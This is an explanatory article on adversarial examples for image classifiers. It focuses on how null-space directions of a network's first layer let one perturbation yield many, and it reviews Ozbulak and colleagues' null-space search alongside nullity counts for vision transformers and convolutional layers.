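# Generating many adversarial examples from one perturbation using null-space directions

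## Adversarial examples, norm budgets and null spaces

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. The input is usually an image. An attacker takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then assigns it to another class, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014, and many attacks and defences have been published since. The same networks can also be completely insensitive to certain other changes, including changes large enough to spoil the picture for a human viewer, though this is less well known.

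An attacker who has found one perturbation that makes a network misclassify an image may be able to produce many others without running the attack again. If some directions of change have no effect on the network's first layer, adding any change along those directions to the perturbation should leave the output exactly the same. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure called the null-space search. How much the search yields depends on which networks have such directions and on how large the total change may be.

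### Classifiers and budgets

An image can be represented as a vector x of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 entries. A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Most systems then convert the logits into probabilities, but that step uses only the logits, so two inputs with identical logits get the same label and the same confidence.

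*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a standard definition of the attack. For an input x with true class y, an adversarial example is a point x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. The vector δ is the perturbation, the norm ‖·‖ measures its size, and the limit ε is the norm budget. In a targeted attack, the classifier must assign x′ to a wrong class that the attacker picked in advance.

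The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε, independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so under an ℓ2 budget a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others.

The running example for images is a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. One storage step is then 1/255, so the budget allows each value to move up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces the use of this budget as the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). Customary limits vary by dataset. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms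 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, allows 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are close to pure black and white. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses models trained and tested at 4/255.

A perturbation that changes all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has Euclidean length (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. One that changes a single entry by 8/255 has length 0.03. Both use the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget can make a much larger Euclidean change by altering many pixels at once. Zhao describes the norm ball as a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker may do, and says its merit is that other people can reproduce it. Neither the ℓ∞ norm nor the Euclidean norm models human eyesight.

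### How an attacker finds one perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ changes that score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, this change is largest when every entry moves by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n while the budget stays fixed, so in high dimensions many invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

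A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If all the weights have magnitude m and ε = 8/255, choosing the best sign for each entry of the perturbation shifts the score by about 96m. With random signs, the perturbation is the same size but its effects mostly cancel, so the typical shift is about 1.7m, some 55 times smaller.

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss (a number that is high when the output is wrong) behaves roughly as if it were. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, relies on this. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value rose, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of size ε:

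x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Using this single step with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. After each one the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and then projects back into the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is simple clipping: any entry of δ above ε becomes ε, and any entry below −ε becomes −ε. In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection,

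xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where the gradient is taken at xₜ. FGSM is the one-step case. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points inside the budget, since one failed run proves little.

Those random restarts can already produce many adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the end points were distinct, with angles close to 90° between them. An attacker can therefore collect varied perturbations for one image. However, each requires a new run with repeated gradient computations, and similar losses don't guarantee identical logits. The null-space method is narrower but needs much less computation. It creates new perturbations by addition alone, and the output is known beforehand.

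### Null space, row space and rank

The dot product w·δ explains why small changes can have a large effect and also why some changes have none. If δ is at right angles to w, then w·δ = 0, however long δ is.

A network's first layer computes many such dot products at once. In a fully connected layer the weights form a matrix W with one row for each output value and one column for each input value, and the layer returns Wx, usually plus a constant vector b. (Some authors, Ozbulak and colleagues among them, put the input on the left of the matrix, which swaps rows and columns but changes nothing of substance.) The null space of W, also known as its kernel, is the set of all vectors v with Wv = 0. Because the layer is linear,

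W(x + v) + b = Wx + Wv + b = Wx + b

for every input x and every v in the null space. The sum of two null-space vectors is again in the null space, and so is any multiple of one. A single nonzero null vector therefore gives a whole line of changes without effect on the layer, and two independent ones give a plane.

Each entry of Wv is the dot product of one row of W with v, so v lies in the null space exactly when it is perpendicular to every row. The row space is the set of all vectors built by scaling and adding the rows, so it is perpendicular to the null space. Any perturbation splits uniquely into a row-space part and a null-space part, and only the row-space part affects the layer's output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for any linear layer in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* and call the null-space part "harmless". The word refers only to the network's output, and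 a large enough harmless perturbation can still make a picture unrecognisable to people.

How many such directions are there? The rank of W is the number of independent rows, which is also the dimension of the row space. The nullity is the dimension of the null space. The rank-nullity theorem ties them to the number of columns n:

rank(W) + nullity(W) = n

The vector v has n free entries, and each independent row imposes one equation on them, which removes one degree of freedom. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has too few equations to force v to be zero, so its null space always contains a nonzero vector. A layer with at least as many outputs as inputs has a nonzero null vector only if its columns are linearly dependent.

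Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained a digit classifier whose first layer maps the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image to 32 numbers. The layer's null space has 784 − 32 = 752 dimensions. They found it with the singular value decomposition, which factorises the layer's weight matrix as W = USVᵀ. The columns of V that correspond to zero singular values form a basis of the null space. On average, 96% of the squared length of a perturbation in a random direction lies in this null space and does not affect the network's output.

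By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to x equals Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so it is a combination of the rows of W and lies entirely in the row space. The vector of the gradient's signs may not. For example, if W has the single row (2, 1), the gradient points along (2, 1), but the sign vector is (1, 1), which has a component along the null direction (1, −2). An FGSM or PGD perturbation can therefore contain a null-space part that uses some of the norm budget without contributing to the attack.

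### From the first layer to the whole network

Later layers depend on the input only through the first layer's output, so two inputs that produce the same values there also produce the same values at every later layer and the same logits, however nonlinear those layers are. Ozbulak and colleagues use the term feature collision for two different inputs that produce identical values at some layer. A collision at the first layer is easy to construct because it requires only linear algebra. If x + δ is an adversarial example and v is in the null space of W, then x + δ + v has exactly the same logits. It still counts as an adversarial example if the size of δ + v stays within the budget.

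The attacker changes the input and leaves the weights alone, although the method is sometimes described as "null-space perturbations of weights". The attacker computes the null space of the first layer's weight matrix W and adds a vector from that space to the input. This requires access to the first layer's weights but not to the training data, and no gradients are needed once the null space is known. The directions are also the same for every image. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the null space depends on the model, not on the sample.

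Many image networks first normalise each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation σ, so W acts on the normalised values, but norm budgets usually apply to the raw pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for instance, places normalisation inside the classifier and measures every perturbation on the 0-to-1 scale. A pixel change v reaches W as v/σ, so one has to multiply each entry of a null vector of W by the σ of its channel to get a pixel change before comparing its size with 8/255.

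### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three inputs, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and a first layer W with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The layer returns two numbers:

h₁ = x₁ + x₃
h₂ = x₂ + x₃

The network then computes one score, s = h₁ − h₂, and predicts class A if s is positive and class B otherwise. With only two classes, it can use a single score instead of two logits.

Neither row of W is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. W has three columns, so by the rank-nullity theorem its nullity is 3 − 2 = 1, and its null space is a line. The vector n = (1, 1, −1) lies on this line because its dot products with the two rows are 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Every other null vector is a multiple tn. Adding tn to an input raises x₁ and x₂ by t and lowers x₃ by t, so the changes cancel in both sums.

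For example, the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gives h = (1.1, 0.9) and s = 0.2, which is class A. Adding 0.1n changes the input to (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) but leaves h and s unchanged. Adding 0.4n to the original input instead gives (1.0, 0.8, 0.1). The third value has fallen from the middle of the range almost to the bottom, but h is still (1.1, 0.9). Any further layers after h would therefore receive the same two numbers for all three inputs, however many layers there were and whatever activation functions they used.

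## The null-space search and the claim that one attack yields many

In the three-input network above, moving along one line changed every input value but not the score. Ozbulak and colleagues do the same with commonly used networks, and then with images that an attack has already altered.

Earlier researchers had found pairs of different images with nearly identical features, usually by using gradient descent to change one image step by step until its logits came close to those of the other. Those collisions were approximate, and the theory behind them relied on ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Many newer architectures use other activations, but they all have trained weights. Ozbulak's team therefore looked for collisions in the weights, where linear algebra can make them exact.

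### Three definitions of a collision

Under the broadest definition, given earlier, two distinct inputs x₁ and x₂ produce the same values at layer k, whatever the cause. This is written f⁽ᵏ⁾(x₁) = f⁽ᵏ⁾(x₂), where f⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the values at layer k for input x.

An activation-induced collision occurs when the activation function α maps different values to the same output, so that α(f⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(x₁)) = α(f⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(x₂)). For example, ReLU turns both −5 and −10 into 0. The sigmoid function is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different numbers to exactly the same value, but its outputs are nearly equal when both numbers are very large or both are very negative.

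A weight-induced collision occurs when two input vectors to layer k, x₁ and x₂, satisfy Wₖ(x₁ − x₂) = 0, meaning that their difference lies in the null space of the layer's weights. At the first layer, these vectors are the images themselves. At any later layer, an attacker would still have to find two images that produce them.

An ordinary image classifier must have collisions, meaning different inputs that produce the same output. A typical ImageNet model takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000 logits. Ozbulak and colleagues cite Brouwer's invariance of domain, a topological theorem which implies that no continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can give every input its own output. This holds for any weights, but the theorem doesn't show how to compute a colliding pair or how far apart the two inputs are. Adding a null vector of the first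 layer to an input produces such a pair, and the vector's length is the distance between them.

### The zero-eigenvalue lemma

The central result of the article, Lemma 1, concerns a fully connected layer whose weight matrix W has n columns. A weight-induced collision can occur at that layer only if zero is an eigenvalue of the n × n matrix WᵀW. If the layer is the first in the network, the condition is also sufficient. (In the article's notation the product is WWᵀ.)

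For the proof, suppose zero is an eigenvalue of WᵀW. Then the rank of WᵀW is below n. W has the same rank, so by the rank-nullity theorem its nullity is at least 1, and some nonzero vector φ satisfies Wφ = 0. For any input h to the layer, W(h + φ) = Wh. At the first layer h is the input x, so x and x + φ collide. Conversely, two distinct vectors that collide differ by a nonzero d with Wd = 0, so WᵀWd = 0 and zero is an eigenvalue of WᵀW.

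For the three-input network, WᵀW has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, −1), the null vector n found earlier by hand.

At later layers the lemma gives only a necessary condition, because the earlier layers must also be able to produce h + φ. Suppose a network has a single input x, its first layer returns (x, 2x), and its second layer adds the two numbers. The second layer has the null vector (1, −1). Moving along it from (x, 2x) gives (x + t, 2x − t), which the first layer can produce only if t = 0. The whole network computes 3x, so no two inputs give the same output, even though the second layer has a null space. Chen and colleagues prove in general for two linear layers that a null vector of the second matrix matters only if the first matrix maps some change in the input to it.

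Ozbulak and colleagues give one condition under which a later layer does yield collisions. If h lies in the interior of the set of vectors that the earlier layers can produce, adding a small enough multiple of φ to h gives another vector in that set, so some input x′ produces it. Layers that follow a ReLU often don't meet this condition, because ReLU outputs are never negative and any h with a zero entry therefore lies on the edge of the set. Even when a suitable x′ exists, finding it requires solving a system of nonlinear equations, so the team works with the first layer.

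A first-layer collision carries through to the output only if the network makes predictions deterministically and no branch bypasses the first layer and takes the raw image as input. The first condition rules out dropout (randomly switching off units) outside training. ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, meet the second because their shortcut connections start after the first convolution.

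### The search step by step

The null-space search needs the first layer's weights, one matrix factorisation and an addition.

1. Arrange the weights of the first layer as a matrix W. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, each filter becomes one row. ResNet-50 has 64 first-layer filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so W is 64 × 147.
2. Compute a basis of the null space of W.
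3. Choose a basis vector φ and a scaling factor β, and form ψ(x, φ) = x + βφ.
4. If W acts on windows of the image instead of the whole image, put a copy of φ in every window. The perturbation is then P = β[φ … φ]ᵀ, with one row per window.

The fourth step uses a remark that extends the lemma to convolutions. If the windows of the image are written as the rows of a matrix V, the layer multiplies each row by the same weights, and adding φ to every row leaves all the products unchanged. For real images, this is guaranteed only if no two windows share a pixel. Vision transformers meet that requirement because they cut the image into separate square patches and pass each one through the same linear layer.

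An attacker can use a different basis vector and multiplier for each patch, P = [β₁φ₁ … βₜφₜ]ᵀ, and can set some multipliers to zero to leave part of the picture untouched. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so even a single φ gives the attacker 196 multipliers to choose freely. Liu and colleagues also mix all the basis vectors within a patch, λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with arbitrary coefficients. In their example, the model makes identical predictions for the clean and noisy images.

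These choices affect how the perturbation looks. In the supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues show 36 basis vectors of ResNet-50, each repeated across an image, and the results are nearly solid colours. Random selections of basis vectors look like ordinary noise, and repeating chosen vectors in a pattern produces visible regular designs.

The published definition of the method has mismatched dimensions. In it, the first weight matrix W₁ has q rows and p columns, the input x has q entries, and φ has p entries with W₁φ = 0, so x + βφ adds vectors of different lengths. The proof of the lemma makes clear that φ must have one entry per input value and that the layer must map it to zero. An implementer who computes the null space of the transposed matrix by mistake will get vectors on the output side of the layer, which can't be added to an image.

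The search uses no labels and no loss function, so it works the same way whether the network classifies an image, labels each pixel (segmentation) or draws boxes around objects (localisation).

### Starting from an adversarial example

The attacker first runs an ordinary attack, then applies the search to its result to get many adversarial examples. Ozbulak and colleagues use PGD for classification. For segmentation, they use the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA), which three of them published in 2019.

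They write the attack as x′ = Ω_ε(x), where Ω_ε stands for any method with budget ε, and print the combined step as

x̂ = x′ + ψ(x′, φ)

This formula counts x′ twice. Since ψ(x′, φ) already means x′ + βφ, the right-hand side equals 2x′ + βφ, an image with all its pixel values doubled. The surrounding text describes the adversarial example as the input to the search, so the intended formula is

x̂ = x′ + βφ

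The three-input network shows the difference. Its original input was (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), with score 0.2 and class A. Suppose an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 lowers x₁ by 0.12 and raises x₂ by the same amount. This gives x′ = (0.48, 0.52, 0.5), with h = (0.98, 1.02) and a score of −0.04, so the network now predicts class B. Adding 0.03n gives (0.51, 0.55, 0.47), which leaves h unchanged, so the score is still −0.04. The total perturbation from the original input is (−0.09, 0.15, −0.03), which just fits the budget. The printed formula would instead give (0.99, 1.07, 0.97), with h = (1.96, 2.04) and a score of −0.08, and the second input value would exceed the maximum of 1.

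Every multiple of n with a coefficient between −0.03 and 0.03 works equally well here, so one attack has produced infinitely many adversarial examples with the same score, all on one short line segment.

### What the team tested

The broadest evidence is a survey of 19 trained networks: ten for classification, five for segmentation and four for localisation. For each, Ozbulak and colleagues count the weight matrices that have a null space, the matrices with fewer outputs than inputs, the total nullity over all layers and the nullity of the first layer. Every network has null vectors in at least one layer, but only 15 have any in the first layer, where the search operates.

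The totals over all layers run from 3,392 to 110,267, but they do not count the directions in which someone can change an image. For later layers, they include null vectors that the earlier layers may be unable to produce, like the (1, −1) in the one-input example. VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, has a total of 53,357, but the search cannot start on it because its first-layer nullity is zero.

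In the supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues found a first-layer nullity of 83 in each of three versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, against 84 in the ordinary one. They also compared the basis vectors of several ResNets, whose first layers have the same shape, and found none in common, so an attacker has to compute new ones for each model.

The demonstrations on images are mostly example pictures. In one, a repeated null vector of ResNet-50 visibly distorts a photograph without changing the prediction. Others show altered images that get the same top five predictions from ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, or the same mask from a segmentation version of MobileNet-V3, a compact convolutional network. The only image experiment with a stated sample size uses 100 images, and it concerns measures of image similarity, not attacks.

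Ozbulak and colleagues present a single figure of adversarial families, with PGD examples for ViT-Base and their top six predictions, and ASMA examples for MobileNet-V3 and their predicted masks. They write that the added perturbation respects the ℓ∞ limit of the original attack. However, neither the article nor the supplement gives ε, the β values, the number of images tried or the share of attempts that stayed within the limit. The figure therefore shows that such families can exist for chosen images, but not how often an attacker would find one or how large it would be.

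The supplement does give values of β for one ordinary photograph and ResNet-50. They start at 8 and double at each step, up to 8192 according to the text and 2048 according to the caption. These values help little in judging the adversarial families, because even the smallest produces a large change. In a vector of length 1 with 147 entries, a typical entry is about 0.08, so β = 8 changes a typical value by about 0.66. If the network receives the usual normalised colours, that is about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly five times the running budget of 8/255.

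Chen and colleagues offer independent support for part of the claim. They add null vectors of increasing size to images that already carry an adversarial perturbation or random noise, and the output stays the same each time. Because they want to show that a perturbation's size doesn't determine its effect, they don't try to keep the sum within a budget. Their result confirms that the output stays the same, which the algebra already guaranteed, but it doesn't show how many of the new images still count as adversarial examples.

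Ozbulak and colleagues conclude from their demonstration that "the adversarial risk associated with DNNs [deep neural networks] is worse than previously thought", because each adversarial example may come with countless others that share its features. This conclusion assumes that the risk rises with the number of adversarial examples, which none of their experiments measures. They plan a large study of whether networks with higher nullity are easier to attack.

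They also suggest reducing nullity through methods such as structured pruning, spectral normalisation and weight decay. At least two of these look unpromising at the first layer. Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix W by its largest singular value, which doesn't change its null space. Structured pruning that removes filters deletes rows of W but leaves the number of input values fixed, so the nullity stays the same or rises.

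### Rounding error

In exact arithmetic Wφ is zero. A computer stores about 7 significant digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision, so the φ it computes is slightly off, and Wφ comes out as a very small number.

Ozbulak and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50. They built one input from each of the 84 basis vectors by repeating the vector, then plotted the largest output of the first convolution and of the later residual blocks. All the values lie between 0 and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The values for the residual blocks are probably differences from the response to an input of zeros, although the caption describes them as the outputs themselves. A standard ResNet-50 adds learned constants after its first convolution, so even an input of zeros produces values far above 10⁻¹⁴ after that point.

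Chen and colleagues made a more direct measurement, also with ResNet-50 but on CIFAR-10. They computed null vectors for the whole image, added them to real images and compared the network's final outputs before and after. The root mean squared difference was 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the smallest perturbations and 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for perturbations 32 times larger. Adversarial perturbations over the same range of sizes moved the outputs by 5.5 to 11.3. Rounding error this small could change a label only if the two highest logits were almost exactly tied.

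Rounding matters more in deciding which vectors belong to the null space. The usual method is singular value decomposition, but computed singular values are rarely exactly zero. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, treats a singular value as zero if it is below a set fraction of the largest one. By default, this fraction is the machine precision times the larger dimension of the matrix, which for a 768 × 768 matrix is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ in single precision and 2 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision. A direction with a relative singular value of 10⁻⁵ therefore counts as null in single precision but not in double precision. The documentation of NumPy, which SciPy builds on, advises users to choose another tolerance if they know more about the errors in their matrix.

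This could matter for ViT-Base. With 16 × 16 patches, its first layer takes 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values and returns 768, so the dimensions alone do not guarantee any null vector. But Ozbulak and colleagues count 13, and Liu and colleagues count 2. The two teams may have used different released weights or different tolerances. If some of the 13 directions are only nearly null, their effect on the layer grows in proportion to β, and the collisions in the PGD figure may be very close instead of exact.

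Saving the image introduces a much larger error than the arithmetic does. An 8-bit file rounds each colour value to the nearest 1/255, which can shift it by up to 0.002, and these shifts don't usually lie in the null space. Clipping values outside the range from 0 to 1 causes the same problem. When Chen and colleagues generate large null-space changes, they add a penalty for values outside that range to keep the images valid. Rounding to 8 bits usually won't change the label, but the outputs will no longer agree to 14 decimal places.

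### From the 2022 preprint to the 2026 article

Ozbulak's team first posted the work on 31 May 2022, and *Scientific Reports* published it in February 2026. The method and the survey figures are the same in both versions, but the theory is more careful in the later one.

The largest correction concerns layers after the first. In the preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues state that a zero eigenvalue at any layer is enough to make two inputs share an output. Their proof adds φ to the vector arriving at the layer without showing that any input produces the sum. From this they conclude that collisions are inevitable in every network with a layer that has fewer outputs than inputs. The one-input network that computes 3x is a counterexample, since its second layer takes two numbers and returns one, yet different inputs always give different outputs. The 2026 lemma treats a zero eigenvalue as sufficient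 only at the first layer, and the theorem on inevitability now covers only the first weight matrix. Ozbulak and colleagues also changed the abstract to announce sufficient conditions for collisions instead of "necessary conditions".

The summary of the survey is also weaker, describing collisions in popular networks as "inevitable" in 2022 but "highly likely" in 2026. The topological argument that the article now includes shows that "inevitable" was right for classifiers with more input values than classes. "Highly likely" suits collisions that come from the weights of the first layer, since 4 of the 19 networks have no such collisions.

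A claim about network size also changed. In the preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues argue that adding a row or a column to a weight matrix can only lower the smallest eigenvalue or leave it unchanged, so wider networks collide more easily. This is true when a layer gains an input, but when it gains an output, the smallest eigenvalue can only rise or stay the same. For instance, giving the three-input network a third output equal to x₃ removes its null space. Since the image fixes the number of inputs to the first layer, adding filters there cannot increase the number of null directions.

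The supplement to the 2026 article makes a different argument, about matrices with random entries. Ozbulak and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the matrix grows, and they present this as evidence for approximate rather than exact collisions. The theorem they cite is for square matrices, and their extension to other shapes cannot hold in general, because the smallest singular value of a random layer with twice as many outputs as inputs grows with the layer's size.

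Ozbulak and colleagues warned in 2022 that rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷ in single precision or 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision might grow from layer to layer, making the final outputs similar but not identical. By 2026 they had the ResNet-50 plot and concluded that the error does not affect their findings. Measurements by Chen's team support this conclusion for double precision.

The adversarial part changed least from the preprint, which has the same kind of figure, with PGD on ViT-Base and ASMA on MobileNet-V3, and the same doubled x′ in the formula. The preprint also draws the same conclusion about risk without reporting success rates.

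## Which networks have image changes that the first layer ignores

Ozbulak and colleagues found null vectors in the first layers of 15 of the 19 networks they surveyed. Each vector describes a change to one window of an image, the small block of pixels that a filter covers at one position. In a vision transformer the windows are separate patches, so an attacker can copy such a change directly into a picture. In most convolutional networks the windows overlap, and a change that has no effect in one window usually has an effect in the next.

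### One window and the whole image

Two matrices can describe the same first layer. The matrix W from the null-space search multiplies a single window, while a much larger matrix A multiplies the whole image. A has one column for every pixel value and one row for every number the layer returns, so a filter applied at 100 positions fills 100 rows. Most entries of A are zero because each output depends only on the pixels in its own window.

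The null space of W is the patch-level null space, and the null space of A is the image-level null space. An attacker who can only submit images needs the image-level one. A change v to the whole image is in the image-level null space exactly when every window of v is in the null space of W. If W has no null vectors and the windows cover the whole image, then A has none either. But W can have many null vectors while A has none, because when windows overlap, there may be no nonzero v that meets this condition in every window.

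### Fully connected layers

In a fully connected first layer, one window covers the whole image, so W and A are the same matrix. The 752 directions that Li and Short's digit classifier ignores are therefore changes to the whole image.

Those directions contain most of what a person sees. Li and Short took the null-space part of one image and added the row-space part of another, scaled down to 20%. The result looks like the first image, but the network assigns it to the class of the second with high confidence. (They had also trained the network on scaled-down digits, so that the faint part would still register.)

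Adding units to the first layer reduces its nullity, the number of independent image changes it ignores. Chen and colleagues widened the first layer of a five-layer fully connected network and found that the nullity fell by one for each added unit, reaching zero at 784 units for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. But few large image classifiers start with a fully connected layer, where each unit would need 150,528 weights for a 224 × 224 colour image.

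### Separate patches

In a vision transformer, a patch of r × r pixels in three colours has 3r² values, and the first layer turns them into d numbers, where d is the embedding width. Liu and colleagues point out that a null space must exist whenever 3r² is larger than d. Patches don't overlap, so null vectors for different patches can be chosen independently, and the nullity for the whole image is the nullity for one patch times the number of patches.

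DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, is the most favourable case in the survey by Ozbulak's team. Its first layer reduces the 768 values of each 16 × 16 patch to 192 numbers, so it ignores 768 − 192 = 576 directions per patch. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches, so the layer ignores 196 × 576 = 112,896 of the image's 150,528 directions, or three quarters.

The table below gives the same calculation for other vision transformers. Liu's team computed the ViT nullities from pretrained weights, and the DeiT figures come from Ozbulak's survey.

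| Model | Patch size | Values per patch | Embedding width | Directions ignored per patch | Directions ignored in a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 112,896 (75%) |
| ViT-Small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 131,712 (87.5%) |
| ViT-Small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 75,264 (50%) |
| ViT-Base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 112,896 (75%) |
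| ViT-Base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 or 13 | 392 or 2,548 (0.3% or 1.7%) |
| DeiT-Base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 1 | 196 (0.1%) |
| ViT-Base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 100,352 (67%) |
| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

The share of directions that the first layer ignores depends as much on patch size as on model size. In ViT-Base, the first layer ignores three quarters of all directions with 32 × 32 patches, almost none with 16 × 16 patches and none with 8 × 8 patches.

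The same rule covers newer image encoders. Meta's DINOv3 models, released in 2025, use 16 × 16 patches, which hold 768 values each. The small version has an embedding width of 384, so it ignores at least 384 directions per patch, or half of the total. The large version has a width of 1,024 and the biggest has 4,096, both more than the number of values in a patch. A widely used size of Google's SigLIP 2, also from 2025, maps the 588 values of a 14 × 14 patch to 1,152 numbers. These wider models have a null space only if their trained weights happen to be rank-deficient.

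### Why the counts for ViT-Base differ

Different tolerances are a more likely reason for the counts of 2 and 13 than different released weights. This explanation requires some singular values to be tiny but not exactly zero, and training can produce such values. Each training step changes the rows of W by multiples of the patches in the current batch. Some pixel patterns, such as colours that alternate sharply from one pixel to the next, hardly ever occur in photographs, so training rarely adjusts the layer's response to them. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then reduces that response towards zero. This would leave a series of smaller and smaller singular values with no clear gap between "zero" and "small", so the count would depend on the software's tolerance.

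DeiT-Tiny doesn't have this problem. Its W has only 192 rows, so at least 576 directions have no effect at any tolerance.

Ozbulak and colleagues also use ViT-Base in their PGD figure, which is their main demonstration of adversarial families for classification. If the network uses 16 × 16-pixel patches, as the count of 13 suggests, the attacker had at most 2,548 directions available.

### Overlapping windows

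A short one-dimensional signal shows how overlap causes trouble. Take a filter with weights (1, −2, 1), which computes the first value minus twice the second plus the third. It ignores the window (1, 0, −1), because 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The null-space search would then repeat this vector to fill the signal:

1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1

If the filter moves one step at a time, its second window is (0, −1, 1), which gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The third window gives −3, and the fourth gives 0 again. The repeated vector is therefore not in the null space of the whole layer.

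The filter measures how much a signal bends, so its output is zero everywhere for a straight line such as 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4. A starting value and a slope determine a straight line, so the layer's null space has two dimensions, however long the signal is.

Two common design choices change this result:

- **Padding.** Many networks add zeros around the edge of the input so that the output keeps the same size. The filter then also has to give zero on the windows (0, x₁, x₂) and (x₅, x₆, 0). No straight line except zero itself satisfies both conditions, so the null space disappears.
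- **Stride.** The stride is the number of steps the filter moves between windows. With a stride of 3 and no padding, the six values form two separate windows. The repeated signal then gives zero in both, and the null space has four dimensions.

Li and Short describe the same effects in two dimensions. A single 3 × 3 filter without padding turns a 28 × 28 image into a 26 × 26 output, which usually leaves 784 − 676 = 108 null directions. With padding that preserves the image size, there are usually none. Six filters without padding impose 6 × 676 = 4,056 equations on 784 pixel values, and Li and Short think the filters are unlikely to share a null direction.

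### A formula for convolutional layers

Chen and colleagues give a general formula for the image-level nullity, which they call Corollary 1. It assumes that no filter is a combination of the others and that the filters are at least as wide as the stride. (With a larger stride, some pixels would fall between the windows and have no effect at all.) If the layer has more inputs than outputs, then

image-level nullity = C_in·H_in·W_in − C_out·H_out·W_out

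where C is the number of channels and H and W are the height and width, before and after the layer. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, the nullity is zero.

The formula gives the right answers for the short signal: 6 − 4 = 2 without padding, 6 − 6 = 0 with padding and 6 − 2 = 4 with a stride of 3. It also works for vision transformers, whose first layer is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size. For DeiT-Tiny it gives 150,528 − 196 × 192 = 112,896, as before.

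The two conditions aren't enough to prove the corollary, because the proof also needs the matrix A to have the largest possible rank. The conditions don't always guarantee this, although Chen's team asserts that they do. For example, the filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) are independent. Sliding them without padding over a signal of six values gives eight outputs, so the corollary gives a nullity of zero. But both filters only compute differences between neighbouring values, so adding a constant to the whole signal doesn't change the outputs, and the true nullity is 1.

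In such a case the weights are in a special arrangement, and a tiny random change to them would remove the null vector. The formula is therefore a good guide for trained weights, although a nullity of zero is expected rather than guaranteed. The other half of the corollary always holds, because the rank of a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't exceed its number of outputs, so its nullity is at least the stated value.

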